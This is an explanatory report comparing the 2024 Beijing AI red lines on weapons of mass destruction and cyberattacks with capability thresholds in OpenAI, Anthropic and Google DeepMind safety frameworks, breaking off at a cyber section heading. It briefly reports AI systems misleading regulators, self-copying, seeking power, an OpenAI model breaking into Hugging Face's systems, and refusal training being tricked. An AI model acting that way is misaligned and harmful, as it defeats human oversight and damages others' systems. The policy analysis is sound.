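# The 2024 Beijing red lines on weapons and cyberattacks compared with AI developers' capability thresholds

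## What are the Beijing red lines and developers' capability thresholds?

The Beijing red lines are five limits on artificial intelligence (AI) that a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed in March 2024. Each describes something that no AI system should do or be able to do. Capability thresholds are levels of ability that companies building the most advanced AI models define for their own models. A model that reaches one requires specified safeguards or a fuller analysis of the risk.

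Scientists and companies both worry that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or could break into protected computer systems. But a red line marks an outcome to prevent, while a threshold marks a point at which a company must do more. Companies expect some model to reach their thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI then released the model with added safeguards.

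### The Beijing meeting

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Four scientists convened the first, near Oxford in October 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

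The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts were the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. The participants spent the first day on technical and regulatory questions and finished with a joint statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI.

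The dialogues' own website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement, while AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, counted 24. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Governance specialists also signed, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The few signers from industry all came from Chinese firms, and the best known are Zhang Peng, who runs the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The website lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among the Beijing signers, although Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed the next statement, in Venice that September. The red lines and the thresholds therefore have different authors, and nobody drafted either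 set to match the other.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines. Under the first four, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The fifth prohibits AI systems from consistently misleading their designers or regulators about whether they might cross any of the other four.

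The wording of the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks matters most for a comparison with the companies. The signers opposed any system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", as well as violations of the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. They also ruled out any system that could "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". They did not specify how to measure whether a system crosses these lines, but called for methods to turn the lines into tests before any model came near them.

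The statement is not binding. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, classifies the IDAIS text as applying mainly to governments rather than the private sector, and most of the text's practical proposals are for governments to carry out, such as keeping a register of the largest models. No government signed it. The organisers reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm", and Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* described the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit support. But the organisers' account of enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence of government policy. AI Safety in China found the signatures of two men from Zhipu AI and ByteDance notable because neither had previously voiced major concern about the risks of advanced AI, but it pointed out that the two firms had not committed to any concrete measure.

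The statement does have respected signers who agreed across a political divide. They described their list as incomplete and promised to build on it. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its Venice meeting, cites the Beijing lines as an example of the limits that developers should have to respect.

### How capability thresholds arose

Two companies had already published thresholds when the scientists met in Beijing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first, issuing its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic defined levels of capability and paired each with the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The company called these pairings AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic promised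 to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the protections were not ready.

The advantage of this design is that nobody has to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, so people who expect it next year and people who expect it in twenty years can agree on what should happen if it does. The drawback is that everything then depends on people judging where to put the threshold and whether a given model has reached it.

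OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the first (beta) version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) called it a living document for tracking, evaluating, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks. In that version, OpenAI graded each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously.

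Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. Google DeepMind (2024) first set its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that staff define a CCL by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the smallest set of abilities it would need to take one of those paths. Staff then run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model has come to a CCL.

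Four days after Google DeepMind's first version appeared, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. That promise brought the companies closer to a red line than most of them had come on their own. But it was voluntary, and each company could decide for itself what was intolerable. At the same summit, the head of Concordia AI argued for an international consensus on which risks no country should tolerate.

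METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later compared the safety policies that companies had published. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that predates the 2026 revisions, lists twelve policies and gives capability thresholds as the first element they share. All twelve come from companies outside China. Zhipu AI is not on the list, although its chief executive signed the Beijing statement and the company signed the Seoul commitments.

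According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act have since drawn on these documents. The companies still write their own thresholds. For example, OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

### The versions in force

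All three companies have rewritten their frameworks since the first editions, so a claim about "Anthropic's threshold" or "OpenAI's threshold" needs a date. The latest published versions are these:

| Developer | Document | First version | Latest version | Names of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | No common scale; each threshold stands alone |
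| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 | High, Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Tracked Capability Level, Critical Capability Level |

Anthropic has changed its policy most often, with five versions between February and July 2026 alone. Two of its revisions altered the policy's design. In October 2024 Anthropic adopted the term "capability threshold" and stopped tying its decisions to tests fixed in advance, because such tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early. Instead, its staff had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker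 protections, the world might end up less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to meet its full recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It also continues to adjust the thresholds, and in May 2026 it rewrote the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

In April 2025, OpenAI cut its scale to two levels, High and Critical. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route without ready precedent. A model that could make familiar cyberattacks much cheaper and more frequent would be High, and one that could carry out attacks that weren't possible before would be Critical.

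This is the oldest of the three texts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to suit more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into its systems.) When OpenAI rated Astra two weeks later, it still used the Critical threshold of April 2025.

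Google DeepMind added its lower level, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), in April 2026. TCLs concern significant harm that falls short of the severe harm covered by CCLs, and Google DeepMind applies proportionate precautions to them.

### Terms that recur in the definitions

These documents depend heavily on a few technical terms, and several disputes about whether a model has crossed a line come from disagreement over what one of those terms means.

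Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. Suppose a driver who has never changed brake pads gives up after a day of trying alone, then finishes in two hours with a mechanic on the phone. The difference is the uplift the mechanic provides. The weapons red line is about uplift, though the signers did not use the word.

Uplift depends on a baseline, meaning the tools the person is assumed to have already. The phone call helped the driver much more if she had only a wrench than if she had a printed manual and a hundred free videos. OpenAI sets the baseline for its High biological and chemical threshold at the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A model can therefore count as dangerous under either policy even if it adds little to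 what other models already offer.

Testers cannot let volunteers build a real weapon to measure uplift, so they use proxy tests, which are harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. The results are informative only to the extent that the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, which is uncertain for every proxy test of a model.

Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse of an ability without removing the ability itself, much as a pharmacy keeps its morphine in a locked cabinet and gives it only to people with a prescription. AI developers train models to refuse certain requests, screen conversations with separate programs called classifiers, and reserve some functions for vetted customers. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief with a copy could run it without the other protections. The danger that remains once safeguards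 are in place is called the residual risk.

The last two terms belong to cybersecurity. A zero-day is a software flaw that the people who could fix it don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. It is like a burglar discovering that a popular lock springs open when struck in a certain spot. Until the manufacturer finds out, he can open every door with that lock, however careful the owner is.

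A hardened target is a system with strong, current security protections. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity uses both terms. One way for a model to reach it is to find zero-days in many hardened systems and develop working ways to exploit them without human help. How hardened a system must be to count is partly a matter of judgement, since security comes in degrees and protections that are strong now may be weak a year later.

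## How does the weapons red line compare with developers' biological and chemical thresholds?

The Beijing signers and the three companies are both worried about AI that helps people make weapons capable of mass killing, but their limits cover different cases. The red line applies to helping anyone, including a government, with any weapon of mass destruction, including a nuclear one. However, its main clause mentions only designing a weapon. The companies' thresholds cover more of the work, in some cases everything from obtaining an agent to releasing it. But OpenAI and Anthropic limit theirs to chemical and biological weapons, and all three companies are mainly concerned with individuals and small groups. A model could therefore cross the red line without reaching any of the companies' thresholds, and the reverse is also possible.

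### The wording of the red line

The red line on weapons of mass destruction, which IDAIS printed under the heading "Assisting Weapon Development", is one sentence, and almost every term in it is open to interpretation. It rules out any system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" such weapons "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention".

The signers limited uplift with the words "substantially increase", but they gave neither a baseline nor an amount. Suppose that 2 in 100 trained teams could design a working weapon with the tools of 2021, 6 in 100 could do it with the AI models of 2023, and 8 in 100 could do it with a new model. The new model would quadruple the teams' success rate compared with 2021 but raise it by a third compared with 2023. Two testers using different baselines could fairly disagree about whether the increase is substantial.

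In the cyberattack red line, the signers wrote that no system should "be able to" do certain things, but in the weapons red line they wrote that no system should increase what other people can do. A model with dangerous knowledge therefore doesn't cross the weapons red line as long as its safeguards reliably keep it from sharing that knowledge. The companies measure ability before they count safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, bases its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) on the danger from a model "absent mitigation measures". A model can therefore reach a company's threshold without crossing the weapons red line if its safeguards work.

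The broadest word in the sentence is "actors", which the signers did not define. In ordinary use it covers a lone individual, a terrorist group, a company and a national weapons laboratory. The IDAIS scientists chose a narrower focus at their fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from the university institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, carries the London statement in full. The statement concerns malicious non-state actors, by which its signers meant individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. They also asked leading countries to test whether AI systems give "meaningful uplift" for biological misuse to experts as well as non-experts, which is close to the companies' own wording. But the London signers did not amend the Beijing red line, which still covers governments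 on its ordinary meaning.

"Design" is the narrowest word in the weapons red line. To make a biological weapon, someone has to choose or create an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it, keep it stable and spread it. With a known agent, much of the design already exists, either in nature or from a past weapons program, and an attacker may well fail at the later steps. A model that helped a person with those steps might not help with design at all.

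The signers probably meant to cover that kind of help. Their heading refers to weapon development, and the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, described the line as a ban on systems that "enable building weapons of mass destruction". AI Safety in China also summarised it as a line against assisting weapon development. These summaries are good evidence of how people understood the line at the time, but the sentence the signers endorsed is about design.

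The signers did not define "weapons of mass destruction" either. In 1948 a United Nations commission used the term for atomic weapons, radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable effects. Any usual definition includes nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, among them the United States and China, and their laboratories still work on warheads. Taken literally, the red line forbids any AI system from giving those laboratories substantial help with warhead design, a consequence the signers may not have considered. None of the three companies sets a threshold for such help.

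### Who violates the conventions?

The clause about the conventions has two possible meanings, because either the AI system or the actor could be the one doing the violating.

The sentence could mean either that no AI system should violate the conventions or that no AI system should substantially increase the ability of actors to violate them. The comma before "or" favours the first reading, but the second makes better legal sense, since only a state that has joined a treaty can break it.

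What the red line covers depends on whether the clause about violating the conventions refers to the actor or the AI system. If it refers to the actor, the line extends to substantial help with anything the conventions prohibit, including production and stockpiling. That closes the gap left by the word "design", at least for biological and chemical weapons. If it refers to the AI system, the line mainly covers a system that does the forbidden work itself, for example by running an automated laboratory that produces a toxin for an attack, and the word "substantially" would not apply to the clause. A system that only advised a human producer would be a harder case, though one could argue that it violates the conventions by assisting, because both treaties also prohibit certain kinds of assistance.

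### What the conventions prohibit

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The promise also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The opening article does not mention use, but the members have since agreed that the treaty effectively bans it.

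The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1997 and explicitly bans use, along with development, production, stockpiling and transfer. It also forbids members from helping anyone else do these things. The biological treaty forbids its members from helping other states or international organisations make or acquire biological weapons.

Both treaties define a weapon by its purpose. A water company can lawfully store tons of chlorine to disinfect a city's supply, but an army that fills shells with chlorine has made chemical weapons. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) similarly defines a chemical weapon as a chemical used intentionally to kill or harm with its toxic properties.

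The treaties set no minimum scale. A state that makes enough nerve agent to murder one person has violated the chemical convention, even though one murder is not mass destruction. Quantity matters mainly as evidence of purpose, since a laboratory that tests antidotes needs a little nerve agent but not a large stockpile. The second half of the red line therefore covers much smaller harms than the first half or most of the companies' thresholds do.

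A test based on purpose works better for inspectors than for people who evaluate AI models. Inspectors can infer what a program is for from its staff, orders, buildings and records, but someone testing a model before its release has no program to examine. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen can give the same explanation to a vaccine team or a weapons team. The companies avoid this problem by counting the ability toward their thresholds, whatever its eventual use.

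The conventions also bind only states. A terrorist who makes sarin breaks the national law that the chemical convention requires its members to pass, but not the convention itself. Read strictly, the red line would therefore cover help for a government's illegal program but not help for a terrorist group. The signers probably did not intend this. A more sensible interpretation is that "violate" means doing what the conventions forbid, whoever does it, though this reads the word loosely.

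### Thresholds for novices and known weapons

The London signers said AI lowers "the floor for who can cause harm", so that less capable people can attack, and also raises a ceiling, the greatest damage an attack can do. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold that corresponds roughly to the floor and another that corresponds to the ceiling.

OpenAI rates a model High for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual if it adds to what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

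A model therefore reaches High only if it adds something to the tools of 2021 and that addition is enough for a novice to succeed. OpenAI says that the danger at this level is more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents by people who do not work for a state. The red line requires only an increase in ability, so a model could cross it by substantially improving the odds of a design attempt that had almost no chance of success.

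OpenAI covers chemical and biological weapons with a single rating but prioritizes biological tests, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It treats the results as indicators for the whole category. This is a sensible way to ration testing effort, but OpenAI might be slow to notice a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology.

Anthropic calls its corresponding threshold "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". A model reaches it if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (for example, an undergraduate STEM degree) to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

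OpenAI and Anthropic thus describe nearly the same person but different amounts of work. OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's wording joins creation and deployment with "and". A model that could teach a biology graduate to produce a known toxin, but couldn't help spread it, would reach High. Whether it would reach Anthropic's threshold depends on how strictly Anthropic applies that "and". Anthropic also names no baseline for this threshold, although "significantly help" implies one.

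### Thresholds for new weapons

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as one comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent. Class A is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top class of bioterrorism agents, which includes anthrax and smallpox. OpenAI warns that a new agent this severe could kill millions of people, and that society would have few defences against it.

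The other condition for Critical is that a model connected to tools and laboratory equipment can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Here the threat can be "regulated or novel", so a known agent on a government control list is enough. Chemical weapons do not count. Of everything in the companies' documents, this condition is the closest to a ban on AI systems that violate the biological convention themselves.

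A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team using the model to design an agent, check that it works, formulate it and disseminate it. Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

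Several footnotes make this more exact:

- The weapon could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top international programs.
- The specialists whom the model replaces might number in the hundreds.
- Anthropic compares the team with one that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023.

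This wording dates from version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) said it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". It did not describe that threat model there, but the revised text makes it fairly clear. Anthropic assumes that many dangerous people could find money and competent biologists but lack somebody who knows how to make a new weapon, so the danger begins when a model can do that person's job.

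Substitution is easier to test than terms such as "significantly" and "substantially". In principle, testers could give the same harmless task to a team with the model and a team with the specialist, and see whether the first team does as well. But some dangerous models would not fit the description. A model might double the speed of a team that already has a world-leading specialist without being able to replace that specialist. Another might design a dangerous new pathogen but be no use for dissemination. Anthropic's description refers to end-to-end work, with the stages included "as relevant", so the second model might fall short of the threshold. It would still cross the Beijing red line, because design alone is enough there.

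An earlier version of Anthropic's policy was closer to the red line in how it treated states. In March 2025 Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". The word "substantially" and the inclusion of states both resemble the Beijing wording. The current policy has no threshold that names state weapons programs. Anthropic says in a footnote that it is focusing on teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors", and the team it describes could be a private group. A state laboratory might still count as a well-resourced team, but only if it was developing something new.

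### Thresholds for size of harm

Google DeepMind has one critical capability level for the whole CBRN field and does not separate novices from experts or known weapons from new ones. A model reaches this level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in certain reference scenarios that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company measures uplift against a world without generative AI. The field includes help with developing, preparing or carrying out an attack, so it covers all the stages that the red line omits.

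Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, expected deaths rise by 100. Google DeepMind's wording leaves it unclear whether the harm that has to be severe is the 100,000 deaths in the attack or the 100 additional expected deaths. The first reading seems more likely, since the company's glossary describes CCLs as levels that carry a heightened risk of severe harm. But two careful assessors could use different numbers and reach different verdicts.

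The framework does not list the reference scenarios or specify how much money or equipment makes an actor "medium resourced". In its security section, Google DeepMind expects that the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing its weights. That seems to describe a small group better than a government.

The lower CBRN level, the TCL, involves the same actors and scenarios as the higher one. A model reaches the TCL if its uplift creates a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI policy, welcomes the earlier warning but objects that the framework does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. This is a strong objection because nothing else separates the two levels. If a model made it likely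 that someone would carry out an attack killing 200 people, an outsider could not tell from the framework which level the model had reached.

The TCL brings Google DeepMind closer to the conventions than either of the other companies is, because it covers at least some attacks that are too small to count as catastrophes but can still breach a treaty.

### The wordings side by side

The table separates the two clauses of the red line and the two conditions for OpenAI's Critical level, because each covers different ground.

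| Limit | Actor | Baseline | Stage of weapon-making | Type of weapon | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line, design clause | Anyone, including states | None given | Design | Any weapon of mass destruction, including nuclear | Mass destruction |
| Beijing red line, conventions clause | The AI system or the actor it helps | None given | Whatever the conventions prohibit, from development onward | Biological and chemical | No minimum |
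| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | Creation | Known biological and chemical | Severe, as for the whole category |
| OpenAI, Critical, with an expert | Experts | None in the threshold itself | Development | Highly dangerous and new | Possibly millions of deaths |
| OpenAI, Critical, without people | The model | None in the threshold itself | Full engineering or synthesis cycle | Regulated or new biological | Severe, as for the whole category |
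| Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical backgrounds | None given | Creating or obtaining, and deploying | Chemical and biological | Serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel | Well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Design through dissemination | New chemical and biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind, TCL | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Development, preparation or execution | CBRN | Significant but not severe |
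| Google DeepMind, CCL | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Development, preparation or execution | CBRN | Severe |

The companies' baselines differ little in practice. Capable chatbots reached the general public only at the end of 2022, so the tools of 2021 are nearly equivalent to a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of 2023 includes the first generation of such chatbots. The red line does not rule out comparing each new model only with the one before it. Under that method, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model having "substantially" increased anything. The companies' baselines prevent this because all three stay fixed as models improve.

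The companies disagree more about how to classify people. OpenAI sorts them by skill, Google DeepMind by resources, and Anthropic by skill for known weapons and by a mixture of skill and money for new ones. These methods often give the same result, but not always. For example, OpenAI would classify a retired weapons scientist with no money as an expert, while Google DeepMind would classify the same person as a low-resourced actor.

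The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had considerable wealth and trained chemists, and it used a known chemical agent. If a model had helped only people like the cult's members, and only with sarin, it would not have reached either of OpenAI's thresholds or either of Anthropic's, because the members were neither novices nor developers of a new kind of weapon. The model might have reached one of Google DeepMind's levels, depending on whether the cult was "medium resourced".

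The companies could answer that a model is unlikely to help trained chemists without also helping chemistry graduates. This is often true of written knowledge, but less so when the obstacle is practical skill, because an experienced person can act on a hint that a beginner could not use.

### Where nuclear and radiological weapons went

OpenAI began in December 2023 with a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the April 2025 version of its framework, it kept biological and chemical threats as a "Tracked Category", with High and Critical thresholds, and made nuclear and radiological threats a "Research Category", which has no such thresholds. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

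OpenAI is watching for models that could meaningfully enable someone to create a radiological threat. It is also watching for models that could enable someone to develop or gain access to a nuclear threat, or greatly speed this up, "while remaining undetected". The last condition excludes weapons programs that operate in the open, such as those of the recognised nuclear powers, which the Beijing wording includes. If OpenAI found either ability in a model, it plans to strengthen safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the American government.

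To become a Tracked Category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not specify which of these five criteria the nuclear category fails. It is probably measurability, since the company mentions the difficulty of handling classified information, and it can't easily grade a model's answers about warhead design if the correct answers are state secrets. Nuclear weapons are also less of a concern because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

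In October 2024, Anthropic's planned safeguards covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, as did the threshold it added for state programs in March 2025. By May 2026, its weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists the intermediate rewrites but no reason for this change.

Anthropic's policy may still cover nuclear weapons indirectly. It has a separate threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, and it lists weapons development as one such field. For now, however, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this threshold, on the grounds that progress there is easier to assess and could speed up all the other threats. A model that transformed nuclear weapons research would not meet Anthropic's specific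 conditions unless it also transformed AI research.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, widened its coverage. Its first thresholds in this field, in 2024, were for biosecurity alone, while its 2026 framework covers the same four kinds of weapon as the red line. But the company uses one general sentence for the whole field and does not say what nuclear uplift would look like, so its framework is no more specific about nuclear weapons than the red line is.

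The scientists' focus also shifted. In the London statement that Tsinghua AIR published, the section on weapons covers only biology, and the only nuclear disaster it mentions is the Chernobyl reactor accident. The signers did not say they had stopped worrying about nuclear or chemical weapons, but their priorities in 2026 look closer to the companies' than those in the Beijing red line do.

### A state laboratory and a known agent

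A hypothetical case shows the difference between the definitions especially clearly. Suppose a government laboratory wants to build a weapon around a known pathogen, and a model halves the time its scientists need to design it. The model doesn't help novices, because they lack the equipment and practical skill to act on its advice.

This model crosses the red line if halving the time counts as a substantial increase. The laboratory is an actor designing a weapon of mass destruction. It doesn't matter that the pathogen is known, because the signers wrote about designing weapons, not discovering agents.

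The conventions clause probably gives the same result. A state that belongs to the biological convention violates it by developing such a weapon, so the model has increased an actor's ability to violate a treaty. If the clause covers only violations by the AI system, the answer depends on whether helping a state's program counts as a violation. The laboratory might also say it is only studying the pathogen to prepare a defence. The treaty allows protective work, so someone would have to establish the laboratory's real purpose before applying this clause.

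The model does not reach OpenAI's High level, because it does not help novices. It also falls short of Critical, because the experts are not making anything new and still do the laboratory work themselves. It does not meet Anthropic's thresholds either, because the scientists have far more than a basic technical background and the weapon is not novel. It could well have met Anthropic's March 2025 threshold, which described this kind of user, a moderately resourced state program.

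Google DeepMind's levels are harder to apply. A rich state's laboratory is surely not a "low to medium resourced" actor, but a poor state's might be. If it is, the model could reach the TCL or the CCL, depending on the expected harm, because Google DeepMind does not require a new agent.

The companies can reasonably defend this gap. Some states built large biological arsenals long before AI, as the Soviet Union did after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, so a model may add little to what a capable government can already do. A government can also train its own models, which American companies' safeguards won't affect. But this defence is weaker for governments with fewer scientists, which have more to gain from help. The Beijing red line covers these governments, while the companies' thresholds largely leave them out for known agents.

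The red line is just as awkward to apply in the reverse case, where a model reaches developers' thresholds without helping anyone design a weapon. Suppose a model enables a biology graduate to produce and release a known toxin but is useless for designing anything. It reaches OpenAI's High level, could reach Anthropic's non-novel threshold, and reaches one of Google DeepMind's levels if the harm is large enough. But it crosses the red line only on a generous interpretation of "design" or of the conventions clause.

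The uncertainty over whether the red line covers production as well as design affects GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated High for biology and chemistry in September 2026. The rating concerns novices and known threats, so it does not establish that the model substantially helps anyone with design. If the red line also covers production, as the organisers' summary suggests, then a model at the High level has the kind of ability the signers wanted to keep from people. Whether Astra crosses the line would then depend on how much of that ability users can access despite its safeguards.

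## How does the cyberattack red line compare with developers' cyber thresholds?

The cyberattack red line concerns what an AI system can do by itself. It doesn't cover a model that only helps human hackers, however much damage they do. The companies' thresholds focus more on human attackers. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is about help for attackers, and a model can reach OpenAI's High level by letting criminals use familiar methods on many more victims. Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to work without people. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main safety policy, although in April 2026 it withheld a model from general release largely because of its hacking ability.

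### The wording of the red line

The Beijing signers wrote that no AI system should "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that result in serious financial losses or equivalent harm. IDAIS defined none of these terms. The red line doesn't mention human attackers who use AI. This omission may have been deliberate, since the signers had just written about increasing "the ability of actors" in the red line on weapons and could have used the same words here.

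The phrase "able to" means that the signers prohibited the ability to carry out a cyberattack, even if a system never uses it, whereas their red line on power seeking prohibits only actions. They also wanted rules to prevent breaches by "developed or deployed systems", so the red lines cover models that are never released.

It is less clear whether safeguards can take an ability away. On the most natural reading, isolation can keep a system from crossing the red line, but training the model to refuse can't. A system with no connection to any network can't steal from a bank, whatever its model knows. A model trained to refuse still has the ability, and someone may trick it into complying or steal its weights and remove that training.

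The signers also did not say how often an attack has to work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits (working methods of taking advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts. An attacker who can run a model all night needs only one success, so even a success rate that would be incompetent for a human expert could amount to an ability.

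"Autonomously" is the hardest word in the red line to interpret. Suppose a man tells a model to steal money from a certain bank, and the model finds a way in and moves the funds without further help. It is unclear whether the model acted autonomously, because he chose the crime and the victim but the model carried out every step.

An attack that a person orders and an AI carries out probably counts as autonomous. The signers used the word to describe executing an attack, not deciding on one. They ruled out self-copying "without explicit human approval and assistance", but they did not mention approval in the red line on cyberattacks. If an attack were autonomous only when the AI chose the goal, the red line would not cover a system that attacked on a criminal's orders.

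The signers did not say how much help a human can give before an attack stops being autonomous. For example, a person might have to open an account to receive money, or type in a security code once. A tester could reasonably count such an attack as autonomous or not.

"Serious financial losses" is vague because a loss of $50,000 could close a bakery but would barely affect a large bank. The signers wrote "cyberattacks" in the plural, so it is also unclear whether many small losses add up to a serious one. A system that stole $500 from each of 100,000 people would take $50 million without seriously harming most of them.

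"Equivalent harm" presumably includes long power cuts and deaths, such as those caused by an attack on a hospital. It is less clear whether it includes the theft of military secrets, which might cause no financial loss. Anyone applying the phrase has to decide how many deaths or how much lost secrecy equals a given sum of money.

The signers set no condition on the target. A system that can attack only careless victims with old software crosses the line if the losses are serious enough. OpenAI's thresholds set much stricter conditions on the target.

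*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, recommends stating what skills, tools and resources an attack requires and which flaws are in scope. The Beijing red line is a one-sentence principle and understandably includes none of these details, but anyone testing a model against it would have to supply them.

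### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

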